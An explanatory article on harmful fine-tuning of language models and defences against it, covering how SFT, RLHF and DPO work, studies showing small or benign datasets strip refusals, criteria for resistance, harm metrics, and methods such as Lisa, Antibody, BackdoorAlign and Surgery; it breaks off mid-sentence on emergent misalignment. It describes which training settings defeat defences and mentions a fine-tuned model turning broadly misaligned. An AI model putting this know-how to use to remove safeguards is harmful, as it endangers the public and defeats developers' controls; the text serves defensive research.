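# Defences against harmful fine-tuning and their use as learning constraints in RLHF: what works and what fails

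## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what must a defence against it achieve?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with requests it used to refuse. It can be deliberate, as when someone downloads a model's weights and trains the model to stop refusing. It can also be accidental. For example, a company may train a model to answer customers' questions and unintentionally make it refuse less often.

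Harmful fine-tuning is possible because language models are trained to refuse only after they have learned to produce harmful text. A model first learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, which leaves it able to continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. Both methods adjust the model's weights, so anyone who can adjust the weights again can undo the result. Jailbreaks, by contrast, are prompts that bypass a model's refusals without changing its weights.

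*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) argues that a model is unsafe if further training can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves in use. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a research note on the same programme, points out that RLHF and ordinary safeguards govern how a model behaves in use but do little to govern what it can learn next.

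### How fine-tuning changes a model

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This probability distribution over answers is called the model's *policy*. All fine-tuning methods make some answers more likely and others less likely, but they differ in what determines which answers are favoured.

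Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a list of $m$ prompts $x_i$, each with a target answer $y_i$, and changes the weights so that those answers become as likely as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A refusal is one more target answer. Pair a dangerous request with a polite "no" often enough, and the "no" becomes the likeliest reply.

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the recipe that became standard. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the SFT stage. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gives a set of *preference pairs*, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

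From these pairs a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each prompt and answer a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between two rewards into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer it at 88%. The labels are noisy, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

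In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ supplies only the prompts, because the policy generates the answers. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and the whole term is the *KL penalty*. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for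 answers like those it was trained on, and a policy optimised for the score alone will move away from such answers.

How firmly the penalty holds a model in place depends on the size of reward differences relative to $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the known form of the best possible policy under this objective: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, training shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 7 with $\beta = 1$, and about 485 million with $\beta = 0.1$. A reference model that nearly always refuses therefore keeps the trained policy refusing only while the reward for complying is small relative to $\beta$.

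Rafailov and colleagues then use this solution to do without a separate reward model. Turned round, it expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy straight from the pairs:

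$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the number of times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss has no separate KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is still imposed through the reference model in $\rho$. Like SFT, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF learns from answers the policy generates during training.

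None of these four formulas has a term for safety. Safety enters only through the target answers, the comparisons or the reward, and these can favour unsafe behaviour even when the developer is careful. During training, the InstructGPT contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. They prioritised harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

### Why safety training comes undone

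Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models with extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and fine-tuned each on several small or ordinary datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning. The shares before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

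| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no overtly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become generally willing to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues contrast 100 harmful examples with the thousands or millions used in safety training, and conclude that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model.

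None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the ten examples in the third row, which is a problem for defences that rely on screening data. The datasets in the last two rows contained nothing to flag. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, yet one pass of training on either left both models noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless.

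Later measurements show that a model fine-tuned on partly harmful data forgets its safety training, and that it can also learn to give harmful answers. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did their own safety training on a Llama-2 model, then fine-tuned it on movie-review sentiment data mixed with varying amounts of harmful data. The more harmful data they used, the worse the model predicted the safe answers it had learned earlier. In a related run on harmful data alone, it also became better at predicting harmful answers it had never seen. Its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a customer who checks only whether the fine-tuned model does its job would not notice either problem.

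In the same tests, sentiment data with no harmful examples barely affected safety, unlike Alpaca and Dolly. This may be because classifying reviews is a narrow skill, while Alpaca trains a model to comply with instructions of every kind. How much harmless data weakens refusals also depends on the training settings. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) partly because it did little damage to safety, and Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

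The effect persists in models newer than those of 2023. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for models with downloadable weights, reports that harmless fine-tuning raises harmfulness in newer families such as Qwen3, with little loss of ability. The study searched for the most damaging training settings, so its figures describe the worst case for a well-meaning user.

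### Who controls the training

What a defender can do about any of this depends on which parts of the training the defender controls. Three settings cover most cases.

| Setting | Who chooses the data | Who runs the training | What the defender controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains its own model | The developer | The developer | Data, reward, loss, updates and starting weights |
| A company fine-tunes models on customers' data | The customer | The company | Starting weights, loss, updates and a filter on the data |
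| Anyone trains published weights | Anyone | Anyone | The weights, up to the moment of release |

A developer that trains its own model controls every part of the process but may make mistakes. A later round of training for helpfulness may weaken the effects of earlier safety training, or the preference labels may be wrong.

In fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data and pays for the result, and the company runs the training on its own machines. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. Huang and colleagues describe the threat as a dataset in which a fraction $p$ of the examples is harmful, and they allow $p$ to be zero so that the definition includes wholly harmless uploads. They consider careless customers more common than malicious ones. The company can screen uploads, but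 one widely used moderation model let through 7.7% of harmful examples and wrongly rejected 3.6% of harmless ones. Companies don't usually repeat the full safety training after each job, because it costs too much and can undo the customisation that the customer paid for. Fine-tuning services are also not limited to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), since OpenAI added reinforcement learning to its service in December 2024.

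Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the loss, the architecture or the way the model generates text, and no one can enforce a filter or a penalty. The same is true of a closed model if its weights are stolen. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes.

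Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add a route that applies across these settings. People share *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that anyone can attach to a model, and an attacker can publish a compromised one without interfering with anyone else's training run. When a model's weights are public, one person can therefore do the harmful training and others can download the result.

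### Explicit and implicit defences

An *explicit defence* is a limit on what training may change that the defender enforces during fine-tuning. The limit can act on the loss, the reward, the weight updates or the data. For example, a company might mix refusals into every customer's dataset, or a developer might freeze the layers on which refusal seems to depend. The KL penalty is the same kind of limit, although its purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. It protects refusals only if the reference model refuses. All of these limits require control of the training process, so they can be used only in the first two settings.

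An *implicit defence* is a property built into a model's weights so that later harmful training is slow, fails or ruins the model. It doesn't depend on the cooperation of whoever does the training, so it is the only kind of defence that can protect published weights. Companies that offer fine-tuning can use it too.

Most of the literature sorts defences by when they are applied rather than by control over fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues distinguish four stages, which are pre-training (for example, removing dangerous material from the text a model first learns from), alignment (changing the safety training itself), fine-tuning, and post-fine-tuning. Li and colleagues use three, which are pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning. These stages mostly match the division between implicit and explicit defences. Pre-training and alignment-stage defences are implicit, and fine-tuning-stage defences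 are explicit. Post-fine-tuning defences are neither, because they repair a model after the damage and do not constrain it while it learns. Like explicit defences, however, they require someone to have central control of the fine-tuning process, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

The two classifications do not match exactly. During fine-tuning, a method called Security Vectors attaches an extra component that already produces harmful behaviour, so the model itself has little to learn from harmful data. The component is then removed. Huang and colleagues classify the method as a post-fine-tuning defence. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced an implicit defence and compared it with Security Vectors, classes Security Vectors as a method for defenders who control the fine-tuning. That makes it an explicit defence when methods are classified by control, which determines whether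 a given defender can use them.

### Four conditions for a successful defence

The field's standard list of what a defence must do comes from the 2024 *Immunization* paper. Rosati and colleagues wrote it chiefly for defenders who do not control the fine-tuning. They call a model *immunized* if it meets four conditions: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

**Resistance** is the core of it, and the attacker's training budget is the yardstick. Let $f$ be some measure of harmfulness, $\varphi$ the highest value the defender will accept, and $M^*_t$ the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training. A model has *strong* resistance if

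$$f(M^*_t) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so that no amount of training makes it harmful. It has *weak* resistance if harmfulness does eventually pass $\varphi$, but only after more steps than the attacker can pay for. The attacker in this picture has limited means. Someone who can afford to train a large model from scratch has no need to break a defended one, and Rosati and colleagues leave that case to controls on computing power.

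How strict the requirement is depends on $\varphi$. A strict version sets $\varphi$ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A lenient version requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues allow the lenient version as an early research goal but say it should not count as a real defence.

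A defence that holds only under a gentle test does not count as resistance. The number of training steps alone doesn't show how demanding a test was, because the learning rate affects how much each step changes the model. In tests that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran in 2026, a model hardened with a method called TAR regained almost no hazardous biology knowledge in 510 steps at a very low learning rate, but at ten times that rate it regained most of what it had lost in about 66 steps. A claim that a model "withstands 500 steps" therefore means little unless the model was tested at a range of learning rates. The 2024 paper recommends testing everything from rates too low to teach the model anything up to rates high enough to wreck it.

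How much resistance is enough depends on whom the defender wants to stop. The 2026 paper distinguishes a *safety regime*, which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from a *security regime*, which involves motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A modest degree of weak resistance may be worth having against accidental misuse but nearly worthless against motivated attackers, particularly if they share what they make.

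**Stability** requires that, before any fine-tuning, the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. Without this condition, a defence could succeed by making the model useless. Rosati and colleagues also count a defence as unstable if it makes the model easier to jailbreak.

**Generalisation** means that a defence built on one set of harmful examples must hold against others, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. In the in-domain version, the two sets are different samples of the same kind of harm, such as toxic text. In the cross-domain version, a defence built on toxic text, for example, must resist training on answers to dangerous questions. The condition rules out defences that have in effect memorised the defender's own examples. How much cross-domain generalisation one can reasonably expect is an open question, according to the paper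 that proposes the condition.

**Trainability** requires that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks, to about the same level and in about the same number of steps as the undefended one. A defence that prevents all learning fails this requirement. The recommended test uses tasks that models do badly without training, because a model that cannot learn at all would still pass on a task it had already mastered.

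Rosati and colleagues mark trainability as optional, because a model that no one can train at all is still protected. They still list it because many people with no bad intentions will want to break a defence that blocks ordinary customisation. For a fine-tuning company, trainability is essential, since its product is a model that learns. Huang and colleagues, who write about that setting, require only resistance and "stability", by which they mean that the model performs as well on the customer's task after fine-tuning as it would without the defence. This is what Rosati and colleagues call trainability, so two papers that both report good stability may have measured different things.

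All four conditions assume an attacker who uses SFT. The 2024 paper leaves reinforcement learning and preference-based methods such as DPO as a gap for later work, and progress has been slow. Huang and colleagues' survey, in a version that runs to February 2026, tabulates 38 defences, 36 of them with SFT as the fine-tuning method. It calls defences for preference-based training under-explored.

### Measuring harm

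The conditions leave $f$ open, and the choice of measure can change the verdict. Two measures dominate the work on defences.

The *harmful score* is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. It is easy to compute and interpret, but papers measure it in different ways and under different names. Huang and colleagues list moderation models, GPT-4 ratings on a five-point scale and simple searches for refusal phrases. The usual moderation model, as noted above, misses 7.7% of harmful text and flags 3.6% of harmless text, so a difference of a point or two between defences is weak evidence that one is better.

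The *StrongREJECT score* comes from research on jailbreaks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had noticed that many celebrated jailbreaks produced nothing an attacker could use. In one case, researchers had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their score runs from 0 to 1:

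$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

*Refused* is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise. *Specific* and *convincing* are a grading model's ratings of the answer from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0. So does gibberish, because it is neither specific nor convincing. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5.

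Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders with the median rating from five people on each of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the GPT-4 judge used by Qi and colleagues overstated it by 0.21. Both versions of the StrongREJECT grader came within 0.03 of the human ratings. The test used answers to jailbreak prompts, so the errors may differ for fine-tuned models. Still, an error of 0.21 is too small to explain Qi and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where fine-tuning on ten examples raised the average harmfulness rating from 1.13 to 4.75 out of 5.

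The graders go wrong because counting only refusals doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to help from one that can't. Training that damages a model can destroy its habit of refusing along with its knowledge. The damaged model then answers every dangerous question, so a count of refusals rates it as harmful as possible, even though its answers are too poor to help anyone planning harm.

StrongREJECT only partly closes this gap, because its grader may give a high score to a detailed, confident answer whose details are wrong. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that raised the StrongREJECT score most, with no other requirement, some of the resulting models lost nearly all their general ability. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, appeared highly harmful, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. The researchers therefore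 count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

The limit is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues say it may not be a general requirement for a successful attack. An attacker who wants help with weapons research needs a model that has kept its scientific knowledge, but a much less capable model could be enough for one who wants a thousand phishing emails.

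## How do explicit defences constrain supervised fine-tuning?

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can defend the model by changing the data, the loss or the weight updates. Researchers test most of these defences in much the same way. They take training data for an ordinary task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and mix in harmful requests with compliant answers, which make up a share $p$ of the training examples. After fine-tuning, they measure the model's harmful score and its accuracy on the task.

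Harmful scores are comparable only within a paper. Three of the teams below fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews with 20% harmful data and no defence, and the models' harmful scores ranged from 36% to 62%. Each team had done its own safety training first, and the teams used different numbers of examples.

### Changing the data

The simplest defence is to add refusals to the customer's data. Let $D_{\text{user}}$ be the customer's dataset and $D_{\text{safe}}$ a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. The company then trains on both:

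$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{user}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{safe}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second sum grows if the model starts to forget its refusals, so training that lowers the total tends to preserve them.

Adding a handful of refusals to the fine-tuning data is not enough on its own to keep a model safe. *BackdoorAlign*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, fine-tuned two models on the 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' study, together with 11 refusals. On GPT-3.5 Turbo the refusals made little difference. The same 11 examples were much more effective when Wang and colleagues put a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each one, and nowhere else in the training data. Once the model is in use, the company puts the string in front of every prompt. The model has learned to behave safely whenever the string is present, much as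 a sabotaged model can learn to misbehave whenever a trigger is present.

| Answers to harmful requests without a refusal phrase | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.6% | 94.9% |
| The same, plus 11 refusals | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| The same, plus 11 refusals with the secret string | 14.9% | 3.6% |

Counting refusal phrases tends to overstate harm, but GPT-4's ratings show the same pattern. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average harmfulness rating fell from 4.86 out of 5 without a defence to 1.73 with the secret string. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. However, this method does not stop the model from learning the harmful answers. It ties safe behaviour to a string that only the company can add, so it works only while the company serves the model itself and keeps the string secret.

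Filtering removes harmful examples before training starts. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) screened 5,000 examples with a moderation model that misses 7.7% of harmful text. When 10% of the data was harmful, the filter lowered the harmful score from 46% to 35%, about the level they had measured after training on clean data. When 80% was harmful, it lowered the score only from 45% to 43%. About 300 harmful examples get past the filter in that case, and Qi and colleagues needed no more than 100 to undo a model's safety training.

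A filter must either keep an example or drop it. Other methods keep every example and give the suspicious ones less influence. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the model's own tendency to refuse as the detector. For each training example they compare the probability of the given answer $y$ with that of a stock refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$, and turn the result into a weight within each batch:

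$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,r(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r(x_j,y_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose one answer is 10 times as probable as a refusal under the model, and another is one tenth as probable as a refusal. With $\tau=1$, the first example gets 100 times the weight of the second. The table shows the results for 1,000 mathematics examples, 20% of them harmful.

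| Model | Harmful score without → with Antibody | Accuracy without → with Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |

If some harmful examples get through and the model begins to refuse less, the method gives the remaining harmful examples more weight, which can weaken refusals further. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prepare the model before fine-tuning so that harmful examples produce small updates and the model still refuses after a simulated attack. This preparation is an implicit defence, and it accounts for much of the result. On Llama-2-7B, the first part of the preparation alone reduced the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced the score to 4.4%, and adding the second part of the preparation reduced it to 1.2%.

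Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where it only reduced the harmful score from 39.5% to 24.2%. This may be because a helpful answer to an open-ended instruction looks more like compliance with a harmful instruction than a solved equation does.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, learn the weights during training. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler gives each of the customer's examples an adjustable number $w_i$ and converts these numbers into positive weights $s_i$ that sum to 1. The method then repeats two steps:

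1. Update the model on a set of refusals and on the customer's examples, with each example's loss $\ell_i$ multiplied by its weight.
2. Change each $w_i$ in proportion to $-s_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average loss.

Examples gain weight when the model fits them better than average and lose weight when it fits them worse. Because the model is also learning to refuse, compliant answers to harmful requests remain hard to fit, so their weights fall. The comparison with the average is essential because when Hu and colleagues adjusted the weights by each example's loss alone, every weight shrank, which amounts to discarding the customer's data. The name comes from random noise in both steps, which makes the final values a sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible values given the data.

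On film reviews with 20% harmful data, the scheduler lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 61.7% to 1.3%, and accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.7%. With 90% harmful data, the harmful score was 1.5% with the scheduler and 75.9% with Booster, a defence applied before fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval with 10% harmful data, the scheduler lowered the harmful score from 40.7% to 2.3%. It still worked with only 100 refusals. These are among the best figures for any explicit defence, but they come from the team that designed the method. Each harmful example in these tests was harmful as a whole, so a single weight could suppress it.

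### Changing the loss

Lisa, the method that gave Huang and colleagues' paper its name, uses the same two datasets as simple mixing but alternates between them. By default it spends 100 steps on refusals, then 900 on the customer's data, and repeats. Refusals get few steps because each one adds to the cost of the customer's job. During the long stretches on customer data, however, the weights can drift far from where the refusal steps left them. Lisa therefore adds a *proximal term*, a penalty on the distance the weights move within each stretch:

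$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ and $L_{\text{user}}$ are the ordinary SFT losses on the two datasets, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the optimiser takes a fixed number of steps towards each minimum. Huang and colleagues tested the two components separately on film reviews and averaged the results over harmful data shares from 0 to 30%.

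| Training method (Llama-2-7B) | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The proximal term provides most of Lisa's protection. On its own it keeps the model safest, but it also holds the weights so close to their starting point that the model learns the task less well. The refusal steps restore the accuracy but make the model somewhat less safe. With 30% harmful data, Lisa prevented about half of the increase in harmful score that ordinary training caused. It made training about 8% slower.

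Distance between weights is a crude measure, because a small change in the weights can matter a great deal and a large one hardly at all. A KL penalty measures the change in the model's predictions instead:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original safety-trained model. Unlike in RLHF, the divergence compares the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on the customer's training examples. The penalty applies to every change in prediction, including the changes the customer wants.

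Constrained SFT concentrates the restriction on the first few tokens of an answer, where a safety-trained model and a harmfully trained one differ most. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, write its objective as

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

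where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the safety-trained model. The effect is easier to see in the updates. Each token's ordinary SFT update gets multiplied by $2/(1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t})$, where $\rho_t$ is the number of times likelier the current model makes that token than the reference model does. At the start of training $\rho_t=1$ and the multiplier is 1. Once a token has become 10 times likelier, the multiplier is 0.89 with $\beta_t=0.1$ but only 0.02 with $\beta_t=2$. Large values of $\beta_t$ at the start of an answer therefore stop the model from learning new openings, while small values later on leave it free to learn the rest.

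Instead of protecting positions, Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words. Their *safety token regularisation* picks words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalises changes in the scores that the model gives them at each position:

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\left(\ell^{\,\text{base}}_{t,k}-\ell^{\,\theta}_{t,k}\right)^2$$

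$T$ is the length of the text, and $\ell_{t,k}$ is the score of refusal word $k$ at position $t$ before conversion to a probability. After training on Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers 62.3% of the time without the penalty and never with it. For a Llama-3 model of similar size, the penalty reduced the rate from 47.3% to between 4.0% and 13.5%, depending on the refusal words chosen. Bach and Tran warn that constraining tokens alone may not make a model fully safe.

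Surgery, a method from 2026, constrains the model's internal workings. Language models contain hundreds of *attention heads*, components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, often the first, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured how much attention each head $h$ gave to the sink, first on harmful requests with compliant answers and then on harmful requests with refusals. They call the difference between the two averages the head's *sink divergence*, $d_h$. The more harmful data they used in fine-tuning, the more heads had a positive divergence, so their loss penalises positive values:

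$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\max(0,d_h)$$

where $H$ is the set of all heads. The table gives the harmful score and accuracy after training on 1,000 mathematics examples, 10% of them harmful.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% / 64.7% | 27.3% / 77.0% | 27.3% / 90.7% |
| Lisa | 14.8% / 69.5% | 32.2% / 74.9% | 17.2% / 86.4% |
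| Constrained SFT | 17.6% / 67.6% | 13.7% / 81.7% | 18.3% / 90.2% |
| Surgery | 8.9% / 68.5% | 8.2% / 77.1% | 11.3% / 89.7% |

Surgery had the lowest harmful scores, and on Llama-3-8B it also did best on two other sets of harmful requests. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Among models trained with Lisa, raising the harmful share from 0 to 50% increased the number of heads with positive divergence only from 553 to 580. Liu and colleagues also switched off groups of heads to test for a causal link, but their paper is inconsistent about which group's removal made the model safer.

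Surgery is also sensitive to the learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, its harmful score on Llama-3-8B rose to 23.3% and its accuracy fell to 6.2%. A company would have little reason to choose that rate, though, since ordinary SFT reached only 8.7% accuracy with it. At a tenth of the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score was 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary SFT.

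### Changing the update

Another approach restricts which weights can change, or in which directions. The simplest version freezes the weights that seem most important for refusals. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work where freezing did not prevent harmful fine-tuning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing helps against accidental contamination but not against an attacker who controls how much of the data is harmful.

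More selective methods build on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W+\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

The number of columns in $B$, called the *rank*, limits how complicated the correction can be. To discard the part of the correction $\Delta W$ that would undo safety training, Safe LoRA replaces it with $P\,\Delta W$, where $P$ is a projection onto directions in weight space associated with that training. SaLoRA instead adds a fixed safety module to the correction, which keeps the trainable part from disrupting the model's refusals during training.

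Bach and Tran compare both methods with their own by fine-tuning on Alpaca, the set of harmless instructions that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' study. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training with LoRA at rank 16.

| Training method | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| LoRA | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 8.5% |
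| SaLoRA | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Safety token regularisation ("I") | 2.9% | 3.1% |

SaLoRA removed most of the damage to safety, and Safe LoRA removed less than half of it. The Alpaca training data contained nothing harmful, so the comparison measures accidental loss of safety, not resistance to an attacker. It also doesn't measure how well each model learned to follow the Alpaca instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues class Safe LoRA as a repair method because it applies its projection after training. Antidote, another repair method, removes weights identified as responsible for harmful behaviour from the fine-tuned model.

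### Preventing emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour far beyond the training data, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In one case, a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. This problem is harder for explicit defences to address, because a company may want to allow the narrow behaviour while preventing the broader misbehaviour. For example, a security team could have good reasons to train a model on insecure code.

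*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five kinds of intervention by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad code or bad legal, medical and security advice. Two of the interventions are loss penalties: the KL penalty described above and LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal activations.

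Two more interventions supply the bad trait artificially during training, so that training changes the weights less to produce it. *Preventive steering* adds a "persona vector" to the model's activations. This vector is a direction that distinguishes the model's answers under an evil system prompt from those under a helpful one. *Inoculation prompting* instead uses a system prompt that describes the model as evil and malicious. Both the vector and the prompt are removed when the model is in use.

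The fifth intervention interleaves ordinary, harmless instructions with the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues tried choosing these instructions at random and also selecting the ones most likely to help. To select them, they trained several models to be misaligned and scored each candidate example $d$ by

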